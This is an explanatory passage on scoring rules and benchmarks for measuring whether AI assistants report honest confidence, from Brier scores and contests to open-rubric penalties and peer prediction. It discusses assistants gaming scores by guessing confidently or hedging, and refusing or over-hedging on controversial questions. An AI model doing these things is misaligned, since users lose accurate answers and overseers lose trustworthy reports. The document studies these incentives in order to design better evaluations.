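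The strength of the evidence matters even more. The auditor would need only 9 claims if they all had a credence of 90%, but 384 if they all had a credence of 60%. An auditor looking for hedging should therefore pick questions with strong evidence, although people may dismiss these as too easy.

Subtler faults take more claims to detect. It takes about 118 claims to separate the calibrated assistant from the one that always says "75%", and about 135 to separate it from the shaded one. The log score still needs about 29 claims to expose the 50% hedger, because a few heavily penalized errors make its average vary more.

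### When the speaker wants to come first

The proofs that these scoring rules reward honesty assume that the speaker wants the best average score. A speaker who wants to beat a rival may do better by misreporting. Contests can reward exaggeration, as the models of professional forecasters showed, but they can also make the best forecaster hedge.

Suppose two assistants answer the 50 weak claims and a prize goes to the one with the better total Brier score. One knows that each claim is 60% likely. The other says "50%" every time. The informed assistant wins if the share of true claims is above the midpoint between 50% and the number it states. If it says "60%", it needs at least 28 true claims and has a 77% chance of winning. If it says "55%", it needs 27 and its chance is 84%. If it says "51%", it needs 26 and its chance is 90%, even though its expected score per claim has worsened from 0.240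 to 0.248.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2025) proves that hedging can improve a forecaster's chance of winning a contest however many questions there are. Contest organizers had tended to assume that honest reporting is best in the long run. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and everyone else believes 50%. If all of them report almost honestly, the best forecaster improves her chances by moving every report halfway to 50%, provided that there are at least 21 questions and her advantage is large enough. Hedging makes it less likely that bad luck will erase her lead. Weak forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, since more variable scores give them a better chance of catching up.

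The same work finds that two well-matched forecasters will report almost honestly if each is sufficiently unsure of how the other will answer. Monroe and colleagues doubt that this extends to a large group of good forecasters, since each has to beat the best of the others, and winners of real contests have repeatedly exaggerated. But they conjecture that the best forecaster will still usually win. A company that runs a contest to choose a supplier may therefore get a good one, even though it shouldn't use the numbers from the contest.

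Small contests are especially vulnerable to players who distort their answers to place well. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five questions about quantities, with 30 ordinary players and one who knew the true odds. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one answer, and 17.3% when she distorted two.

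The simplest solution is to pay each developer for its own score and publish no ranking. If there can be only one prize, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. For example, with n developers, each could have a chance of winning equal to

(1 + rivals' average Brier score − own Brier score)/n.

The chances add up to 1, and a developer can raise its chance only by improving its own expected score, so honesty is best. But a better score raises the chance only slightly. On the 100 claims, the calibrated assistant would have a 54% chance of winning and the 50% hedger would have 46%. Sempere and Lawsen warn that people won't work hard for such a small advantage, but that rewarding success too steeply brings back the original problem. Monroe and colleagues also recommend showing contestants less of the leaderboard, because those who know they are far ahead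 or far behind have the most to gain by misreporting.

### Speakers who dislike risk

A speaker paid by a proper score earns the most on average by reporting her true credence, but she may also care how much the payment varies. Suppose she receives £100 times (1 − Brier score) for a single claim, and values money by its square root, so that a certain £25 is worth as much to her as a coin toss for £100 or nothing. Her best report is about 83% when her credence is 90%, and about 58% when it is 60%, because she accepts a lower average payment in order to receive more if she is wrong.

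Rewarding her with a chance of a prize instead of pounds removes this motive. The institution offers a fixed prize and draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins if the number is larger than her Brier score. If she said "90%", she has a 99% chance of winning if the claim was true and a 19% chance if it was false. Whatever she feels about risk, she prefers a higher chance of the same prize, and she gets the highest chance by reporting the probability she believes.

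This works in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it in the laboratory and found that participants who received information about the incentives reported less truthfully than those who did not. Their errors tended toward the middle of the scale. When the researchers let people choose directly among the pairs of chances, most didn't choose the one that is best in theory.

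Someone might make this mistake because hedging appears to gain more than it loses. If she moves from "90%" to "80%", her chance of the prize rises from 19% to 36% if the claim is false, and falls only from 99% to 96% if it is true. But the claim is nine times as likely to be true as false, so her overall chance falls from 91% to 90%. That loss is so small that even a slight dislike of being caught out could outweigh it.

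The experiment is a reason to tell human reviewers and analysts in plain words that an honest report gives them the best chance, and to leave out the payment table. It would also be sensible to try the method first on questions with known odds, such as draws from a pot of coloured balls, to see whether people report the odds they were shown. The table is unlikely to confuse a developer with statisticians on staff, but the developer may well dislike risk. Basing the reward on the average score over many claims reduces that risk. Over 1,000 independent claims like those in the example, the standard error of the average Brier score is only about 0.006.

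### Choosing which questions to answer

The calibrated assistant averages 0.165 on the 100 claims. If it could decline the half it is less sure about, it would average 0.09 without having learned anything. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, in general, a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is below ½, should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. With an average of 0.165, she should skip everything between about 21% and 79%. Once her average improves to 0.09, she should skip everything between 10% and 90%. At that point, even a correct "60%" would worsen her average, because it scores 0.16.

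The better her record, then, the more questions she avoids, and the public gets no answer on the uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen propose making forecasters answer every question, or treating a skipped question as though the forecaster had given the median answer of the other participants. For AI assistants, the auditor can simply draw the questions at random from what users ask and put the same list to every developer. (How to score an assistant that still says "I don't know" is a matter for abstention scores.)

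Scoring assistants on the same list of claims matters even if none of them is avoiding any. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations. An honest assistant that happened to get only strong claims would score 0.09, and an equally honest one that got only weak claims would score 0.24.

Weather forecasters try to correct for difficulty with a skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast, typically the long-run frequency of the event. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting under the Brier version becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A Brier skill score stays proper if the reference is the uniform hedge, because "50%" always scores 0.25 and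 dividing by a constant doesn't change anyone's incentives. On this measure, the calibrated assistant improves on the hedge by 34%, constant answers of "75%" by 25%, and constant answers of "99%" by 2%.

Rewarding the number of answers creates a different problem. On platforms that add up points over all questions, forecasters can gain by copying the crowd's median on subjects they know nothing about. Sempere and Lawsen thought that a newcomer to Metaculus, a public forecasting site, could reach the top 100 within a few months this way. An assistant that repeated the prevailing view on every question would also look respectable, so an auditor may want to separately score answers to questions where the evidence conflicts with the prevailing view.

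Timing can also distort the incentives of a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen describe a platform that averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. An event might have a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open for a year, and the same two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. Weighted by probability, the early forecast counts for 0.1 × 1 if the event happens and 0.9 × 2/52, or about 0.035, if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.035), or about 74%, for an event they consider 10% likely.

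Disputed claims often have this lopsided timing, since one leaked document can prove a cover-up in a day, but people may take years to accept that there wasn't one. Sempere and Lawsen correct for this by dividing by the full period the question was due to run, so that each day has the same weight even if the question closes early. An auditor of AI answers could instead fix a date in advance and score each answer once, using whatever has been settled by then. But if true claims are settled sooner than false ones, the settled claims will include too many true ones, and the assistant will gain by leaning toward "true".

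## Scoring worded answers and refusals to answer

The Brier and log scores need a probability, but assistants mostly answer in prose and sometimes decline to answer. Before anyone can score a paragraph about the origin of COVID-19, somebody has to decide what probability it conveys. Readers are the sensible people to ask, since they will act on the answer.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

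An auditor could take the meanings of the words from an official table instead of from readers, but the tables differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three, in which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO.

Readers don't share these meanings either. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. After each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%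 and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges together covered 19 percentage points and shared 10 of them, an overlap of 53%.

The average overlap was 32% with words alone. Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%. Neither a link to the full table nor a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase made a substantial difference. In an earlier survey that Wintle and colleagues describe, people who could click through to the IPCC's table did so one time in eight.

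The meaning of a word like "likely" also depends on the subject. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people in Scotland what "likely" meant in an avalanche forecast. Answers from the public ranged from under 10% to 100%, and 10 of 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less. People also answered differently when asked for a frequency instead of a percentage. A probability that would be low for most events is alarming for an avalanche, which may be why the word's meaning shifts. An auditor therefore can't use a panel's interpretation of "likely" in statements about the weather to score an answer about medicine.

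### Scoring what the readers understood

A workable method is to show each answer to a panel of readers and ask them what probability its author gives to the claim. They should not say how likely they themselves think it is. The auditor scores every reader's number against the truth and averages the results. Under the Brier score, that average is

(m − outcome)² + v,

where m is the average of the readers' numbers and v is their variance. The second term is a charge for ambiguity. Suppose that half of Kent's colleagues had taken "a serious possibility" to mean 20% and the other half 80%. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.09, so the phrase scores 0.34 whether or not anybody attacks Yugoslavia. A plain "50%" would have scored 0.25. This way of scoring therefore makes Kent's phrase worse than saying nothing.

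Milder vagueness adds a smaller penalty. Suppose an assistant writes "likely" about claims it holds with 90% credence, and its readers are evenly split between reading that as 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The expected score is 0.125, compared with 0.09 for "about 90%" if readers take the number at face value. The low average reading accounts for 0.0225 of the extra 0.035, and the disagreement among readers accounts for the other 0.0125. An auditor who averaged the readings first and scored only the average would miss the disagreement.

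Panels need not be large. If readings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 readers has a standard error of 4 points. Using the same panel for every developer helps. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites literature reviews suggesting that each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently but that people differ a great deal from one another, although other researchers dispute the consistency. Readers should also be able to reply "I can't tell", which the auditor can count as 50% on a yes-or-no claim. An assistant that says "it is complicated" 100 times will then score about 0.25, or worse if some readers think they see an opinion in it.

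This score will sometimes penalise an assistant that isn't hedging. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers tend to understate high probabilities and overstate low ones. In studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average. An assistant that is 95% sure and writes "very likely" will therefore seem to have understated its confidence. It can avoid this by also giving the number, which the institution should want.

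### Models as readers and as writers

Human panels are slow and expensive, so developers will want to use language models as the readers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven words and phrases, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The human average is misleading because some people think "possible" means close to zero and others think it means close to 50%.

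The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. For most models, the second number was close to the first, but a few did no better than chance. It would take little effort to run this test before relying on a model to interpret such phrases. Consistent answers are not enough, though. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, each model's answers varied less, but the differences between models grew.

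A more serious problem is that models interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true, as Belem and colleagues (2024) found. People do this too, but much less. A model used as a reader might therefore credit an assistant with more confidence when the two agree, and mark it down for departing from the prevailing view. An auditor could replace the claim with a neutral placeholder before the model reads the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) takes a similar precaution in building a dictionary of hedging phrases. Three models, guided by human ratings and instructed to ignore the factual content, rate the confidence each phrase conveys from 0 to 100. The paper then fits a distribution to the ratings, so the dictionary keeps their spread as well as their average.

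A dictionary still can't replace people who read the whole answer. Steyvers and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues review, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answer whether or not the answer was accurate. An assistant could write "probably" and then add six paragraphs of detail that leave users more confident than that word warrants.

In their written answers, models seem to hedge too little at least as often as too much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues (2025) that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness and use few hedging words, and an experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94% whatever the quality of their explanations. It also reviews a result closer to what fear of blame would produce, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more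 severe or the user sounded anxious. An auditor can check for this by asking the same question in calm and worried words.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune models to use hedges that match their confidence. The method estimates a model's confidence in each assertion by comparing it with several other answers the model gives to the same question, then chooses a hedge using the average meanings that people give to 35 common expressions. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reports that this kind of fine-tuning made models' hedges better calibrated. But the method measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same misconception every time would learn to state it as a certainty. Someone still has to score the hedges against settled claims.

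### Giving "I don't know" a score

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around popular misconceptions, is an early example of how refusals can distort a score. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "no comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. TruthfulQA therefore scores informativeness separately. The second score identifies models that avoid falsehoods by refusing to answer, but it doesn't settle how to weigh truthfulness against informativeness.

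*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which each response is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would get as many right as possible while not attempting those on which it is not confident. The implementation documented in Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* combines the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly (c) and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a is the share of questions attempted, the F-score is 2c/(1 + a). One more attempt raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. To raise its score, a model with an F-score of 40% should therefore answer anything it is more than 20% sure of, and a model with a lower F-score should answer at even lower confidence.

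### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests don't even go that far. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame these tests for the persistence of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and most of its authors have worked at OpenAI.

Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

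Later training removes many of these mistakes, but developers choose between methods and models largely by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Under that score, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing a date gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so it scores better on average than it would by admitting ignorance. Accuracy gives credit for correct answers but no blame for errors, so the commitment threshold is zero.

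Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The nine included SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

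The researchers illustrate the effect by asking two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first in the usual way and then with an instruction that only correct answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, as usual | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, as usual | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
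| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. (OpenAI had published somewhat different figures for the same comparison in September 2025, but they showed the same pattern.) Deducting a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, 13.9 to 12.9, so even a small penalty is enough to correct the ranking.

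### Stating the penalty in the question

How harsh the penalty for a wrong answer should be depends on the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a test's instructions don't state the penalty, the test may reward whichever model happens to be as cautious as the examiner.

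They therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses L points. Answering is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L), according to the formula for the commitment threshold with credit of 1 and blame of L. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The examiner can create the same incentives by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and L/(1 + L) for declining. In the experiment, the researchers used this second version, which they thought easier to understand.

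They tested four models released in 2025, again on all 4,326 questions, with and without a simple consistency check. In the check, each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if they didn't, it said "I don't know". The table shows results without the check, then with it. The error rates were calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

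| Model | Accuracy, usual test | Errors, usual test | Score, open rubric, L = 0 | Score, open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the usual test, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer that cared about its leaderboard rank would have left it out. Under open rubrics, the check improved all four models at every penalty. The gains at L = 0 are less impressive than they look. Declining is pointless there, so the researchers changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers.

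In the usual test, the check withheld some correct answers along with the errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 19 points of errors and 10 points of correct answers, so roughly a third of the withheld answers were right. This benefits any user who minds an error more than about half as much as they value a correct answer. For GPT-5, less than a fifth of the withheld answers were right.

At penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, the score for declining every question. To break even, a model must be right on 75% of the questions it answers at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. The models were told the penalty and declined more often as it rose, but not often enough to reach those rates.

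### When an error penalty rewards silence

OpenAI sums up the remedy as "Penalize confident errors more than you penalize uncertainty." Asymmetric blame already does this, and it makes institutions over-hedge. The two diagnoses are compatible because they describe incentives that push in opposite directions. An accuracy test sets the confidence needed to answer at zero, which is too low for nearly everyone, whereas a developer afraid of hostile headlines may set it at 95%. The same assistant could invent birthdays for obscure people and refuse to say what the evidence shows about a political scandal. SimpleQA asks about things like the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, and few people complain about answers to such questions, so its results don't show how models behave on questions that do draw complaints.

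An error penalty rewards too much silence whenever its threshold is higher than the user's. At L = 9, a user who would act on anything above 80% loses every answer with a credence between 80% and 90%. The danger is greater for a model that can't tell strong claims from weak ones. If an assistant knew only that 75% of the 100 disputed claims were true, any penalty above 3 would make it best to decline all of them. When a model scores below zero, as it does here at L = 3 and L = 9, its developer can raise the score by teaching it when it is likely to be wrong, but it is easier to teach it to say "I don't know" to everything.

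The easy route no longer works if the penalty varies. Here is how four ways of answering the 100 claims would score if a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0 and declining earns L/(1 + L).

| Behaviour | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated threshold | 75 | 75 | 82.5 | 90 | 80.6 |
| Answers everything | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 |
| Answers only the strong half | 45 | 70 | 82.5 | 90 | 71.9 |
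| Never answers | 0 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 53.8 |

Someone who looked only at the column for L = 9 could not distinguish the ideal assistant from one that never speaks. The low penalties expose it. (In the version that deducts L for each error, a mistake at L = 9 costs nine times as much as one at L = 1, so a plain average of those scores would give the harshest test most of the weight.)

### Asking for the probability instead

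Varying the penalty finely enough amounts to scoring a stated probability. Suppose that the examiner asks the same question at every reward for declining, from 0 to 1, and that the assistant answers when the reward is below some cut-off q and declines when it is above. Its average score is

1 − (1 − q)²/2 if its answer is right, and

½ − q²/2 if its answer is wrong.

The assistant gets an extra half point for being right and loses half the Brier score it would have got by stating q, so its best cut-off is its credence. This is the earlier result about users with evenly spread thresholds, from the speaker's perspective. The assistant can therefore save everyone trouble by giving its best answer and saying once how sure it is.

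The score has to include credit for correct answers. Without it, a model could get a perfect result by answering every question wrongly and claiming 0% confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues criticise the calibration measure that accompanies Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, and the Brier score for stated confidence has the same flaw. With the credit included, such a model gets half a point per question, the same as one that never answers.

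An honest assistant with credence p expects to score ½ + p²/2 by answering and ½ by refusing, so a refusal loses it p²/2 on average. That is 0.405 points at a credence of 90%, 0.18 at 60% and only 0.005 at 10%. The assistant therefore loses far more by declining an easy question than a hopeless one, and the examiner doesn't have to decide how bad an error is. For a yes-or-no claim, the auditor can treat a refusal as an answer of "50%", which loses an expected 0.16 Brier points at a credence of 90% and 0.01 at 60%.

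This works only if users get the probability too. Some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and Kalai and colleagues think that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with a low probability. In those applications, the auditor should set the threshold for answering according to the harm to users, as a doctor would. Questions with no accepted answer need other methods.

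### What the assistant does when nobody states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A test that states no penalty for errors is closer to real use. It could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be, although someone would have to assess the harm that different errors would cause. They also describe their three grades as deliberately simple, and would like evaluations to handle wording such as "I would guess". The comparison of the four models was not controlled, because the researchers used default settings and did not adjust for cost.

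The first of these limits matters most for over-hedging. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution when told to. A developer could score well at every stated penalty and still release an assistant that avoids every question likely to cause controversy when no penalty is stated.

To find out how often withheld answers would have been right, an auditor can ask each question twice, once as a user would put it and once with an instruction to guess, then check the answers that the assistant withheld the first time. The figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this test. The instruction to guess raised the share of questions it attempted from 36.8% to 98.5%, but the share it answered correctly rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. About 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming that the instruction didn't much change the others. Few users would have wanted those answers, so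 the model was mostly justified in withholding them. If the same test on disputed claims showed that 90% of the withheld answers were right, withholding them would be over-hedging for any user whose threshold for wanting an answer is below 90%.

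## Scoring disputed questions that have no agreed answer

Every score described so far requires somebody to establish whether a claim was true, but on many of the most disputed questions, no verdict would satisfy both sides. If an auditor declares one side right anyway, the other side will say that the score measures agreement with the auditor, and they may be right. A developer that wanted a good score would then train its assistant to share the auditor's opinions. If the auditor instead drops every disputed question, the score will cover only questions on which developers had little reason to hedge, where scoring rules aren't needed.

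How much of this objection survives depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Can an auditor score it? |
|---|---|---|
| A date will settle it | Will official figures show more unemployment next year than this year? | Yes, when the figures come out |
| Evidence has settled it, but the public still disputes it | Did fraud change the winner of the 2020 American presidential election? | Yes, if the auditor can defend the way it established the answer |
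| Experts disagree | Did the virus that causes COVID-19 come out of a laboratory? | Only indirectly |
| It turns on values | Is abortion wrong? | No |

Many political questions have both a factual and a moral part. Whether a government should raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs the rise would eliminate, and partly on how much lost jobs matter compared with higher pay. An auditor can split the question and score only the part about how many jobs would be lost. A score can't show that an assistant is over-hedging when it won't take sides on the moral part, because even people who think that moral claims are true or false can't point to an outcome that would settle them.

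### Turning a dispute into forecasts

Rival answers to an open question often imply different predictions about data not yet collected. An auditor can pick a forthcoming statistic or study, record the probability the assistant gives each possible result, and score those probabilities when the actual result is published. For example, people who disagree about the minimum wage will probably disagree about whether teenage employment will fall in a state that raises it, relative to a neighboring state.

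The auditor doesn't have to check every answer, because a proper score still rewards honesty when there is only some chance of a check (Lehmann 2024, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*). Someone could ask for the probability that each of ten studies will replicate and then repeat just one of them. But the chance of a check must not depend on the truth. In Lehmann's example, a firm asks an adviser how likely it is to go bankrupt but can pay her only if it survives, so she does best to say 0%. Similarly, if an auditor could score answers about the origin of COVID-19 only if somebody proved a laboratory leak, an assistant would do best to say that a leak was certain.

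Forecasts of this kind are a weak test when both answers predict similar data. Suppose a study has a 70% chance of a positive result if a claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. An assistant with credence p in the claim should forecast a positive result with probability 0.4 + 0.3p, which is 67% if p is 90%. If it hedges by treating p as 50%, it will forecast 55%. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.12², or 0.0144. If the auditor could settle the claim and score the assistant's credence directly, the same hedge would worsen the expected score by 0.4², or 0.16. The penalty on the forecast is about eleven times smaller, so the auditor needs many more questions to detect the hedging.

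Comparing forecasts with and without a policy can also give a misleading estimate of its effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't. The difference between the two answers isn't the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are high. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without.

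### Replaying old disputes

An auditor can also take a question that was once open, give the assistant only the evidence available at the time, and score its answer against what we know now. A good case would be the question, in early 2003, of whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The evidence was mixed then and the truth is no longer in doubt, so the case tests judgment on an unsettled question and can still be scored.

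Most models were trained on text that reveals how past disputes ended. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that testing on past questions is difficult without clear information about a model's training data. Its own tests used only events later than the training data of every model. The paper adds that some new kinds of question have no suitable precedent, as was true of pandemics before 2020. An auditor can change the names and dates in the documents and ask afterwards whether the assistant recognises the case, but a famous dispute is hard to disguise.

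The auditor should also draw cases at random, perhaps from the newspapers of the period. Picking only disputes in which most experts turned out to be wrong would favour the hedger, just as reviewing only failures does.

### Panels of mixed politics

When the evidence has settled a question but the public still disagrees, the auditor's main problem is earning trust. One solution is a panel with, say, four members from the left, four from the right and four with no strong allegiance. Before anyone sees the assistants' answers, the auditor publishes the exact wording of each claim, the kinds of evidence that count and the majority required. For the claim about the 2020 election, the rules might allow court findings and recounts but exclude anonymous statements. A claim enters the test only if at least three members of each group reach the same verdict.

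Under this rule, two stubborn members of one group can keep a true but unwelcome claim out of the test. The claims they block will often be the ones developers are most afraid to address, so the auditor should publish the blocked claims and how each group voted.

Panels also make mistakes, and an assistant that expects mistakes has a reason to shade its answers. If a panel reaches the wrong verdict 10% of the time, an assistant that is 90% sure of a claim should expect the panel to call it true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and that is the report with the best expected score. An auditor who knows the error rate e can remove this incentive by using the corrected score

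[(1 − e) × score against the verdict − e × score against the opposite verdict]/(1 − 2e),

which on average equals the score against the truth. But the correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and have nothing to do with the subject, which is hard to believe of a panel on a partisan question.

### Why current consensus makes a poor answer key

Scoring assistants against what most experts think would reward them for matching expert opinion rather than reporting their own credence. Suppose that 80% of experts believe a claim. If the auditor marks it as true, the best report is 100%, even though a fifth of the experts disagree. If the auditor instead measures the squared gap between the assistant's probability and 80%, the best report is 80%. An assistant that has read a new study and lowered its credence to 40% would then lose 0.16 points by honestly reporting 40%,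 and nothing by reporting 80%. In early 2020, an assistant scored against the World Health Organization's position would have received the top score for denying that COVID-19 was airborne.

Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game that pays two strangers if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The game pays players for guessing the majority's answer, so they never report their specialist knowledge. Forecasters who care about their reputations also move their forecasts toward the public view, though for a different reason, but here the auditor would have built the incentive into the score.

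Expert agreement is still good evidence, and an assistant should usually give it a lot of weight, but it is a mistake to score answers as if that agreement were the outcome. Scoring today's answers against a survey of the same experts in five years would be better, since an assistant could then gain by being right before they were. It would still lose points for rejecting an error that the experts continued to hold after five years.

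### Scoring answers against each other

Peer prediction is a family of methods that compare people's answers with one another without simply paying for agreement. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share/predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the respondents' predictions. Respondents earn further points for predicting the shares accurately.

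Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes and expect 90% to say the same. The other 40% correctly say no, since the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The geometric averages of these predictions are about 81% for yes and 16% for no. "Yes" scores ln(0.60/0.81), or about −0.3, and "no" scores ln(0.40/0.16), or about +0.9. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than people predicted.

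This works when the people who know the truth also know about the popular mistake, and the mistaken people don't realize they might be wrong. In a partisan dispute, both sides usually know what the other side thinks. If everybody correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split, both answers earn zero and the auditor learns nothing. Partisans may also care more about which answer wins than about their own points. Lehmann notes that people with a stake in the decision need different incentives.

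The blog post *Surprising Popularity* notes that organisers could apply such a method to almost any topic, even the morality of abortion, because they never need to learn the truth. This is also a reason for auditors to be cautious, since the formula produces a winner whether or not the question has a true answer.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for eliciting honest answers when there is no outcome to check them against, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Most are too complicated to explain to participants. He concludes that nobody can yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

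In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself. But if she expects them to be lazy, it is to be lazy in the same way. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. If they all said 0, they would all win, and none of them could gain by doing the research. But if everybody knows that one of them always does the research, the others have to do it too.

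A forecaster may find something that the other team may have missed, such as an article in an obscure language. To make such misses less likely, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

They tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. Some competed on accuracy, some on closeness to a panel of "superforecasters" (people who had excelled in earlier tournaments), and some for a prize drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the random-prize group. On a second measure, which used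 each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better. As Lehmann objects, these participants were predicting a panel they might well have trusted more than themselves, not a rival team of equals. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how skilled forecasters would behave with one another.

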